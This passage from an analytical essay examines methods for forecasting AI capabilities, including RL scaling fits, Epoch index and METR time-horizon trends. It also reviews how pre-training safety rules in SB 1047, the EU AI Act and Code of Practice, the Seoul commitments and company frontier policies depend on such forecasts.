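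An error of two points here refers to the share of models that exceed the boundary, not to their task scores. If 4% of new models exceed the boundary instead of 2%, the error is two points whether they exceed it by one point or by thirty. In a separate fit based on model size, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Newer models of that size have usually been trained on more tokens, so pretraining accounts for some of the rise, but a forecast that relied on the early boundary for mathematics would have been far too low.

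The two benchmarks where the boundary moved, MATH Level 5 and IFEval, are also the two where post-training helps most. Models with no post-training score far below the boundary on these two but close to it on MMLU-Pro. A forecaster can measure this gap on existing models and should probably expect the boundary to move again where the gap is large.

This method combines the two approaches. The forecaster treats models with similar compute as comparables but uses them to find a range instead of an average, because their spread shows how much difference post-training can make. The curve then links the ranges at different compute levels, so the estimate for a group with few models also draws on neighbouring groups. In the earlier comparison, the curve predicted the next period slightly better than separate compute bins did.

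That comparison stayed within the older models' range of compute, so there is no evidence that the boundary holds for a training run that uses more compute than any before it. The researchers fitted the boundary mostly to downloadable models, many of them fine-tuned by hobbyists. They set it so that 2% of models exceed it, and a leading developer is more likely than most to have one of those models, so the boundary is not a reliable maximum for such a developer. Among leading commercial models, GPQA scores rose with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics competition showed no such pattern.

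A new post-training method can raise the boundary at any time, and the forecaster finds out only when more models than expected exceed it. Frequent refitting is at least practical, because it doesn't require testing every model. By choosing which models to test, the researchers recovered nearly the same curves with about a fifth of the testing, and with about a twentieth on GPQA and MuSR.

### Extending a reinforcement-learning run

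Khatri and colleagues tried to make reinforcement learning as predictable as pretraining, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their formula for the share of problems a model solves is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises. The researchers ignored roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fits less stable. They then fitted the formula to the early part of a run, continued training and compared the predicted scores with the actual ones.

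| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Extended to (GPU-hours) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 2.8 |
| Comparisons of training recipes | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2 |

With stable recipes, the later scores closely followed the extended curves. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other.

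These forecasts predict the end of a run well, but they were made after pretraining had finished and reinforcement learning had begun. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, scores on these held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving, so the formula could have predicted the test scores accurately without predicting the model's broader ability.

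Before training, a developer would have to take the ceiling A from similar past runs, and ceilings vary a lot. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and passed its performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A ceiling taken from a smaller predecessor is therefore likely to be too low, which is another example of the boundary bias of comparable models.

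The formula is also hard to distinguish from one with no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in a run, beyond most researchers' compute budgets, and that several teams instead fit a straight line to the score against the logarithm of compute. In its experiments, both formulas fitted the observed part of the runs almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the observed compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

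A hypothetical run shows why a factor of two is a weak test. Suppose the starting score is 20%, the ceiling is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The straight line matches the curve's level and slope at M.

| Reinforcement-learning compute (GPU-hours) | Curve with a ceiling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 86.1% |

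At double the compute, the forecasts differ by a fifth of a point, which is too little for any practical experiment to detect. At ten times the compute, which is less than the increase from o1 to o3, they differ by almost seven points. The published tests therefore support forecasting the second half of a training run from the first half, but not forecasting the next generation of models from the current one. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a formula that also covers pretraining compute and model size.

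### Trends over release dates

A forecaster who can't model each source of progress can plot the best available score against release date. The slope then includes gains from pretraining, post-training, tools and any other improvements, so the forecaster doesn't have to convert them into effective compute. But the trend describes the best model available on a given date, not a particular training run. A planned model with a tenth of the usual compute gets the same forecast as one trained with a record amount and released on the same date. Postponing the planned model's release by six months would also raise its forecast, even if the model stayed the same.

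The Epoch Capabilities Index is one of two series long enough to be useful. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues to put many benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. That score beat the previous record of 169 and was above the earlier trend.

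The other series comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. To estimate it, METR times people on mostly software tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of that time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

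#### What earlier trends would have forecast

A forecast of the Epoch index depends mainly on whether the trend includes reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024 and reason at length in writing before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress has been two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier models. If the recent rate is 14 points a year, the older rate was about 5 to 7 points.

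| Method | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Older rate, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 142 to 147 |
| 14 points a year, starting from GPT-5 | 168 |
| Straight line through Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | 172 |
| Actual best score | 174 |

A forecaster in mid-2024 would have been about 30 points too low, or about two years of progress at the recent rate, while one in August 2025 could have come within a few points. But the 14-point rate comes partly from models released after August 2025, so the forecast of 168 relies partly on hindsight.

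METR's series has a better record of forecasts published at the time. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with others at METR, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the trend might have sped up in 2024. At that seven-month rate, three doublings over the next 21 months would give 50 × 2³ = 400 minutes, or about 7 hours, a quarter of what METR measured. A doubling every four months would have given about 32 hours.

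METR (2026) re-estimated the long-run trend in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, keeping its old figures for the earliest models, and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. The trend is fitted to models going back to 2019, so the latest few can't change its slope much.

That same month, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of 2026. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the leading model was then Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours, and the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

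So far the January forecast looks more accurate than the correction. If 27 hours grows at the 3.6-month rate until the end of December, it will reach about 35 hours, within Cotra's original range. This comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks and Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the real horizon. Still, Cotra seems to have revised the forecast too far in response to one surprising model.

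The old seven-month doubling trend was also much more accurate when extrapolated from a newer model. It gave a forecast of 7 hours from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but nearly 20 from Opus 4.5. The slope was too low in both cases, but Opus 4.5's score already included most of the progress that the slope had missed.

#### The predecessor plus its last gain

The usual correction for boundary bias, which adds the last gain to the predecessor's score, is also the simplest forecast that uses a trend. If the latest model scored y₂ and the one before it scored y₁, the next should score

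y₂ + (y₂ − y₁) = 2y₂ − y₁

GPT-5 scored 20 points higher on the Epoch index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released just under 14 months earlier. Adding another 20 points for the same interval gives a forecast of 170 for the end of September 2026. The record was 169 until Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 in November. This crude rule therefore did about as well as any fitted line.

It did well partly because the two models were more than a year apart. The rule doubles any error in the latest score and adds the error in the previous one. If the two errors are independent and typically the same size, the resulting forecast error is typically √5, or about 2.2, times as large as the error in one score. Real progress over a year is much larger than that noise, but progress between two models released a few weeks apart may not be.

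Time horizons grow by multiplication, so for them the rule repeats the last ratio. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12, which gives 12 × 12/5 ≈ 29 hours for the next model. That is close to the 27 hours METR measured in November, but mostly by luck. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and repeating the ratio at that pace until November would give around 300 hours.

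METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly exhausted the longest tasks. Putting those two limits into the rule gives forecasts of 5.6 and 871 hours. A forecaster should therefore choose two models about as far apart in time as the forecast is long, and avoid any model whose score is near the most the test can measure.

| Forecast of METR's horizon | Made in | Result |
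|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 7 hours in November 2026 |
| Old trend from Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | Under 20 hours by the end of 2026 |
| Cotra's median | January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 |
| Last ratio applied once to Opus 4.6 | After Opus 4.6 | 29 hours for the next model |
| Last ratio repeated every two and a half months | After Opus 4.6 | Around 300 hours in November 2026 |
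| Cotra's revision | March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 |
| METR's measurement | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

#### Choosing the slope

Epoch AI compared eight trend shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each shape to the early part of a series, measured the error on models from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on the Epoch index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

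Forecasters could not fit a trend for reasoning models before any existed, so in mid-2024 they had only the slower trend to extrapolate. The comparison shows in hindsight which trend shape describes the change, but the next change of method could surprise today's forecasters in the same way.

Progress hadn't sped up on a fourth series, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, though it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three series on which progress did speed up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so progress on other abilities may not have sped up.

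The rate of progress may be changing again. In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

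If the older rate was 14 points a year, continuing it from 174 gives an Epoch index of 188 in November 2027. Doubling that rate gives 202, and the ends of METR's interval give 192 and 216. In a year, a 27-hour time horizon would grow to about 270 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, and to about 90 hours if it doubled every seven months, as it did before.

#### What the units leave out

Even an accurate forecast of a time horizon is hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This difference could distort a trend fitted to older models, but it can't explain the recent speed-up, since leading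 models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) handled these times differently from METR and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate is more reliable, although ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks.

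A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with all shorter tasks. METR (2026) warns that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted Epoch index scores into METR horizons at 80% success and found that they were 33 and 41 times as long as horizons from real work inside OpenAI and Google. Some of that gap comes from comparing tidy test tasks with messy research, but that difference matters to a developer forecasting how useful a model will be in its own offices.

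*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

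## Safety rules that rely on forecasts before training

Some safety rules apply before a model exists. For example, if a law requires stronger security for dangerous models from the first day of training, a developer has to predict whether its planned model will be dangerous. Some rules call for comparing the planned model with existing ones, and others for extrapolating a trend. Many rely on training compute, which the developer knows in advance, instead of a forecast of the model's capabilities.

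SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, originally contained the most explicit comparison rule. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to prevent the most powerful AI models from causing disasters. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Lawmakers had removed the comparison rule before the veto.

### A safety determination before training

Early versions of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability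 counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model.

The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) allowed a developer to reach this conclusion about a model it had not yet trained if the model would score lower than a comparison model on the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The comparison model could be either a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" and is too small for the bill to cover, or a larger one that already has a positive safety determination. This resembles a nearest-neighbour forecast with one neighbour, except that the neighbour's ability serves as an upper limit instead of an estimate.

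The same text also relied on a fitted trend, though less explicitly. It covered models trained with less compute too, if a developer could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. To apply this rule, the developer would have had to estimate how much more efficient training had become since 2024. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, then by 2026 the bill would have covered models trained with as little as about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With no improvement, the threshold would still have been 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers could therefore have disagreed about the threshold by a factor of 36.

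A developer that made a positive determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that made a good-faith error could still comply with the law by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the other requirements. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, this protection did not cover unreasonable determinations.

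Developers that couldn't make the determination could still train their models, but they first had to protect the model against theft, make sure they could shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that named specific tests. They also could not train the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a disaster. After training, they had to test the model's capabilities and could then make the determination from the results.

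The April text required this testing only for models without a positive determination. If a developer decided before training that its model would be harmless, that provision did not require it to check the forecast afterwards. The 30-day rule for errors would have helped only if the developer noticed the error. The lack of a required check seems to be the most serious weakness in the design, because testing a finished model costs far less than training it.

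### From a duty to an exemption

By June, the legislature had changed the determination into an optional "limited duty exemption". The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) now let a developer claim the exemption before training if the planned model would have "an equal or lesser general capability" than a harmless model the bill didn't cover or another exempt model. The developer no longer had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability and needed only "reasonable assurance", which under the bill "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The bill now covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute costing more than $100 million, so nobody had to estimate efficiency gains to know whether it applied.

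| Version of SB 1047 | What a developer did before training | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | Decided whether it could make a positive safety determination | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability |
| 5 June 2024 | Could claim a limited duty exemption | Reasonable assurance that there would be none |
| Committee amendments, 18 June 2024 | Prepared safeguards and a safety protocol, with no exemption | Reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk |

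The invented five-model catalogue shows how much the exemption would have depended on the forecasting method. Suppose a developer plans a run just above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest model in the catalogue, which scored 66%, is clearly harmless. Averaging the two nearest models gives a forecast of 62%, so the planned model appears to qualify for the exemption, but the fitted logistic curve gives 80%, which is above the harmless model's score, so by that method it doesn't. Boundary bias in the averaging method would have made almost any planned model look exempt.

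The bill didn't specify a forecasting method, but developers had to follow guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the best practices of developers of comparable models. The Division could therefore have required them to use a fitted scaling trend.

Few honest forecasts would have shown a record-size general-purpose model merely matching an uncovered one, since more compute usually brings more ability. The exemption might have suited a large but specialised model, or one trained inefficiently. The option of matching another exempt model would probably have mattered more, because once one developer had tested a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and found it harmless, another could have claimed an exemption for a similar run.

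A developer also had to allow for changes after training, because the definition of a hazardous capability included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or modified the model to bring them out. The developer therefore needed to forecast the best performance anyone could get out of the model, not just the pretrained model's average score.

### Why lawmakers removed the exemption

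The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June. In its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee called it confusing that developers had to assess a model "before it exists". It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of the bill, which argued that a developer has to train a model to find out whether the model qualifies, but can't train it until the developer has decided whether it does. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models.

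The Chamber was right that a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, but wrong that this would have stopped all training. A developer unsure about the exemption could have prepared the required safeguards, trained the model and then tested it. The separate duty not to train if an unreasonable risk remained came closest to a ban. It required an even harder forecast, because the developer had to predict both the model's abilities and how well the safeguards would work.

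The committee also saw little sense in exempting some models entirely, because the bill was based on the assumption that models trained with more than a certain amount of compute were inherently risky. Under its amendments, every developer of a covered model had to prepare safeguards before training and assess the finished model before using or releasing it. The developer still had to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that it wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk. But a protocol can include tests during training and conditions for stopping, so the developer doesn't have to predict the model's abilities correctly before training starts.

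Supporters and critics both cited the difficulty of predicting an AI model's capabilities. The Chamber saw this as a reason not to require a judgement before training. The committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which listed the same difficulty among its reasons for regulating early. These positions are compatible. If nobody can forecast a model's capabilities well, it makes sense to require inexpensive precautions for all very large training runs and to judge each model once it can be tested.

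The committee also defended the remaining requirements as modest, because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in compute and developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. But it accepted that compute was an imperfect guide to danger, since a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might one day be dangerous and one trained with 10²⁶ might be harmless. Its amendments therefore let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold starting in 2027.

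In his veto message, Newsom similarly argued that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but has no provision for determining a model's safety before training or for exempting models on that basis.

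### Planned compute under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also has a notification duty that can begin before training, but a developer can meet it without forecasting the model's capabilities. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

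Developers usually know this before training. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, refers to the "considerable planning" and "upfront allocation of compute resources" that training requires. For example, a developer that plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens can calculate

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

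and must notify the Commission, even if it has no idea how the model will score on any benchmark. If the plan were for 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would have to keep counting, since later training could take the total over the threshold.

Forecasts of ability matter if the developer wants to avoid the extra obligations. It can argue that its model, despite its training compute, won't match the most advanced ones. The Commission's guidelines say that the argument should include any benchmark results the developer has, "actual or forecasted", and mention scaling analyses as a possible basis for the forecasts. A developer could therefore use a fitted trend to seek an exemption before the model exists.

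This resembles the exemption in SB 1047 but protects better against a forecast that is too low. The developer has the burden of proof, and its obligations continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify it again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. Promised safeguards don't count as a reason for exemption, so the decision depends on the model itself.

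The Commission doesn't treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, so the level can change after a forecast is made. A model planned today may take a year to finish, and the most advanced models will probably have improved by then. A small developer whose plans stay the same can then justify an exemption more easily, but it has to know how good the leading models are as well as forecast its own model's capabilities.

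The EU's Joint Research Centre has published a possible way to measure this level. One study in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using principal component analysis to combine scores on varied benchmarks into a few numbers, much as Ruan and colleagues did. The method could place finished models on a common scale, but a developer would first have to forecast the benchmark scores of a planned model.

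The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The Code's safe reference models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, contains a duty to forecast and a comparison rule, which lets a developer do less work on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

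A model can serve as the reference for a given risk only if its developer has completed a full risk assessment and found the risk acceptable, or if the model came out before the Code. The company making the comparison must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models. For a rival's model, the company needs all the information a full risk assessment would require, including the model's parameters, or must otherwise show that it knows enough. The reference will therefore usually be one of the company's own earlier models or a model whose parameters can be downloaded.

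To count as similarly safe or safer, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
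- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

A developer could argue for the first and last conditions before training, but not for the one about benchmarks. The Code states that "such benchmarks must have been run", so a forecast of the scores isn't enough. The developer therefore can't establish the status until the model exists, even if it expects the planned model to qualify.

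The allowance for measurement error affects which models qualify. Suppose a new model and the reference model have exactly the same ability, and the developer compares them on ten benchmarks with independent random errors. Ignoring ties, the new model has a 50% chance of scoring lower on each benchmark, so it has about a 0.1% chance of scoring lower on all ten. Without some tolerance, a model with the same ability as the reference would almost never qualify. With too much tolerance, a model that scores slightly higher on every benchmark would qualify, even though that pattern is good evidence that it is more capable.

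A qualifying model needs no independent evaluation for that risk, and its developer doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study the risk after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the usual updates to its report every six months. A developer that wrongly expects a planned model to qualify may therefore have no evaluators ready. Under the Code, a public call for evaluators might stay open for 20 business days, and at least another 20 would be appropriate for most evaluations. The mistake could delay the release by about eight weeks, but it wouldn't put an untested model on the market, which makes the Code much safer in this respect than the early version of SB 1047.

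The Code's security rules use a simpler comparison, exempting a model from all the listed protections against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Almost every model meets this condition at the start of its training run, when it can do very little. If the best downloadable model is about as good as one the developer could train with 10²⁵ FLOP, a model in a run planned for 10²⁶ FLOP would overtake it roughly a tenth of the way through. The developer has to forecast when this will happen because good security takes time to install.

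### Forecast dates and checks during training

The Code also requires developers to estimate when they will need stronger safeguards. They must divide each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For each risk, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and they may use forecasts made jointly with other companies.

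The natural method is to extrapolate the trend in benchmark scores over release dates. If a tier corresponded to a score of 190 on the Epoch index, a developer whose best model scores 174 would reach it in about 14 months at a rate of 14 points a year, or in 7 months at twice that rate. Such a forecast helps the developer decide when to start work on safeguards, but the developer can't use it to tell whether a particular training run will reach the tier. Few tiers correspond to a benchmark score, which also limits the method.

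During training, developers have to run quick evaluations at "trigger points", which they choose and justify in advance. These points can depend on training compute, time, the stage of development, or when the model gets access to new tools. The evaluations can be automatic and less rigorous than those required before release. If they suggest that the risks will soon be unacceptable, the developer has to act before continuing.

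The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) required more at the planning stage than the final version, which dropped the draft's separate measure on planning.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a run | Have a safety framework in place and start assessing the planned model's risks, at the latest four weeks after notifying the Commission | Confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and two weeks before release |
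| Checks during training | Milestones set before training, for example at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute | Trigger points that the developer chooses, with no suggested interval |
| Looking ahead | At each milestone, judge whether the model could reach a tier that lacks adequate safeguards before the next milestone | Act if risks will foreseeably become unacceptable soon |
| Forecast dates | For every tier that depends on an ability the developer's released models lack | For the next tier above the highest one reached |
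| Comparison with a safe model | Only for models derived directly from it | For any model that meets the three conditions |

The draft's milestone rule was probably its most useful feature. A developer would have had to forecast only as far as the next milestone, at two to four times the current effective compute, instead of predicting the finished model from small runs with a thousandth of its compute. The tests of fitted trends support short forecasts much better than long ones. The developer could also have used a new measurement at each milestone to correct the curve.

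Even the draft didn't clearly stop a developer from starting a run before assessing the risks. After learning that it would pass the threshold, the developer had two weeks to notify the Commission and then up to four more weeks to put its framework in place. The final Code's continuous assessment covers the model's whole "lifecycle", but under the Commission's guidelines that begins at the start of the large pretraining run, so the planning stage isn't covered.

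METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for a hypothetical company based mainly on the third draft, never mentions forecasts, but a company following it may still need to make them. The policy requires several safeguards "before developing a model that reaches this risk tier". For models that could carry out cyberattacks as well as a state can, these include strong protection of the model's weights. The company can't test a model for this ability before training it, so it must either forecast the ability or protect every large run.

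METR also warns that scores on the suggested cyber benchmarks don't clearly correspond to the ability to do real harm, so even a perfect forecast of those scores would leave the company unsure whether its model would reach the tier. For models that can automate much of AI research, the sample policy calls for security measures that METR says nobody has developed yet. A company that planned to have those measures in place would need a forecast years before the training run.

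### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to monitor how close their models were to those thresholds. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they promised not to develop or deploy it.

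A company that promises not to develop a model can fully keep that promise only by forecasting the model's capabilities or checking them often during training. The commitments don't specify which of these to use, how accurate a forecast should be, or what "as appropriate" means. A company could compare its planned model with its last one, decide that the two were similar, and reasonably claim to have assessed the risks before training. The commitments are also voluntary, and no regulator checks whether companies keep them.

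### Company policies and effective compute

The first company policies dealt with the problem mainly by testing models at fixed intervals of effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in methods as well as extra training.

| Company | Longest interval in its first policy | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every twofold increase in effective compute (2023) | Evaluates each new frontier model before release (2025) |
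| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase, or every three months (2023) | Fourfold increase, or six months of post-training improvements (2024) |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase, or every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Evaluates its most powerful models "regularly" (2025) |

Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the compute of the last one it tested, using the same methods. Under a twofold rule, it would test the new model 20%, 40% and 80% of the way through the run. Under a fourfold rule, it would test once, at 40%, and under a sixfold rule once, at 60%. These tests may slightly understate the finished model's capabilities, because developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of a run, which often improves the model noticeably.

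An interval rule still relies on a forecast. A company that tests at every fourfold increase assumes that a model with no worrying abilities at one test won't become dangerous before the next. It is using the same model earlier in training as the comparable past model, and assuming a limit on how quickly abilities grow. A sudden gain between two tests would make that assumption false. The three-month limits cover improvements from post-training, which may add little compute.

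In its first policy, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to strengthen its security if it reached "high" risk or forecast that it would. It also promised to have enough safeguards ready by the time a model reached "critical" risk during development. The 2025 version drops the twofold interval. It requires safeguards against High capabilities before release and against Critical ones during development as well, so OpenAI still needs some warning before a model becomes Critical. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, shortly before EU enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matches the Code.

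Google DeepMind's policy uses what it calls early warning evaluations. The company sets an alert level far enough below each dangerous level of ability that a model should not go from below the alert level to dangerous between two rounds of testing. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert level. To set the alert level, it has to forecast how much a model can improve between tests, but it doesn't need to predict the final ability of a model it hasn't started training.

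Anthropic's policy once contained the strictest rule about training. Under the 2024 version, if a model needed stronger security that wasn't ready, Anthropic could not train another model of comparable or greater ability. It would compare the new model with the old one during pretraining and pause training if the new one caught up. Since both models existed by then, Anthropic could apply the rule just by measuring them. But a company that wanted to avoid stopping an expensive run partway through would have needed a forecast before starting it.

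Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards. Its revised policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic both led AI development and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. To apply this promise, the company has to compare itself with its rivals, whose unreleased models it can't see. The policy's comparisons with earlier models lead to published discussions of risk and don't determine whether a training run can start.

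Critics can fairly say that this removes the main consequence of a worrying forecast. If Anthropic forecasts that its next model will need safeguards it can't build in time, the policy no longer requires it to wait unless the narrower conditions apply. The forecast can still help the company prepare, and outsiders can learn more from detailed risk reports than from a pause commitment that nobody tests. But a company under commercial pressure is more likely to act on a forecast if it has said beforehand what it will do.

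### Whether a forecast has changed a decision

There seems to be no public case of a developer cancelling, shrinking or postponing a run for safety reasons because of a forecast made before training. OpenAI showed with GPT-4, and Meta with Llama 3, that a developer can predict some scores in advance, but neither company reported using its forecasts to decide on safeguards.

The closest public example is Anthropic's preparation for Claude Opus 4. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said, based on its testing, that there was a substantial probability its next model would need stronger safeguards against biological and other weapons. Three months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them through testing. Anthropic was right to prepare, and its forecast apparently came from the simplest method, looking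 at the last model and expecting some improvement. It's unclear whether pretraining of Opus 4 had already begun when Anthropic made the forecast, and the company based its final decision on tests of the finished model.

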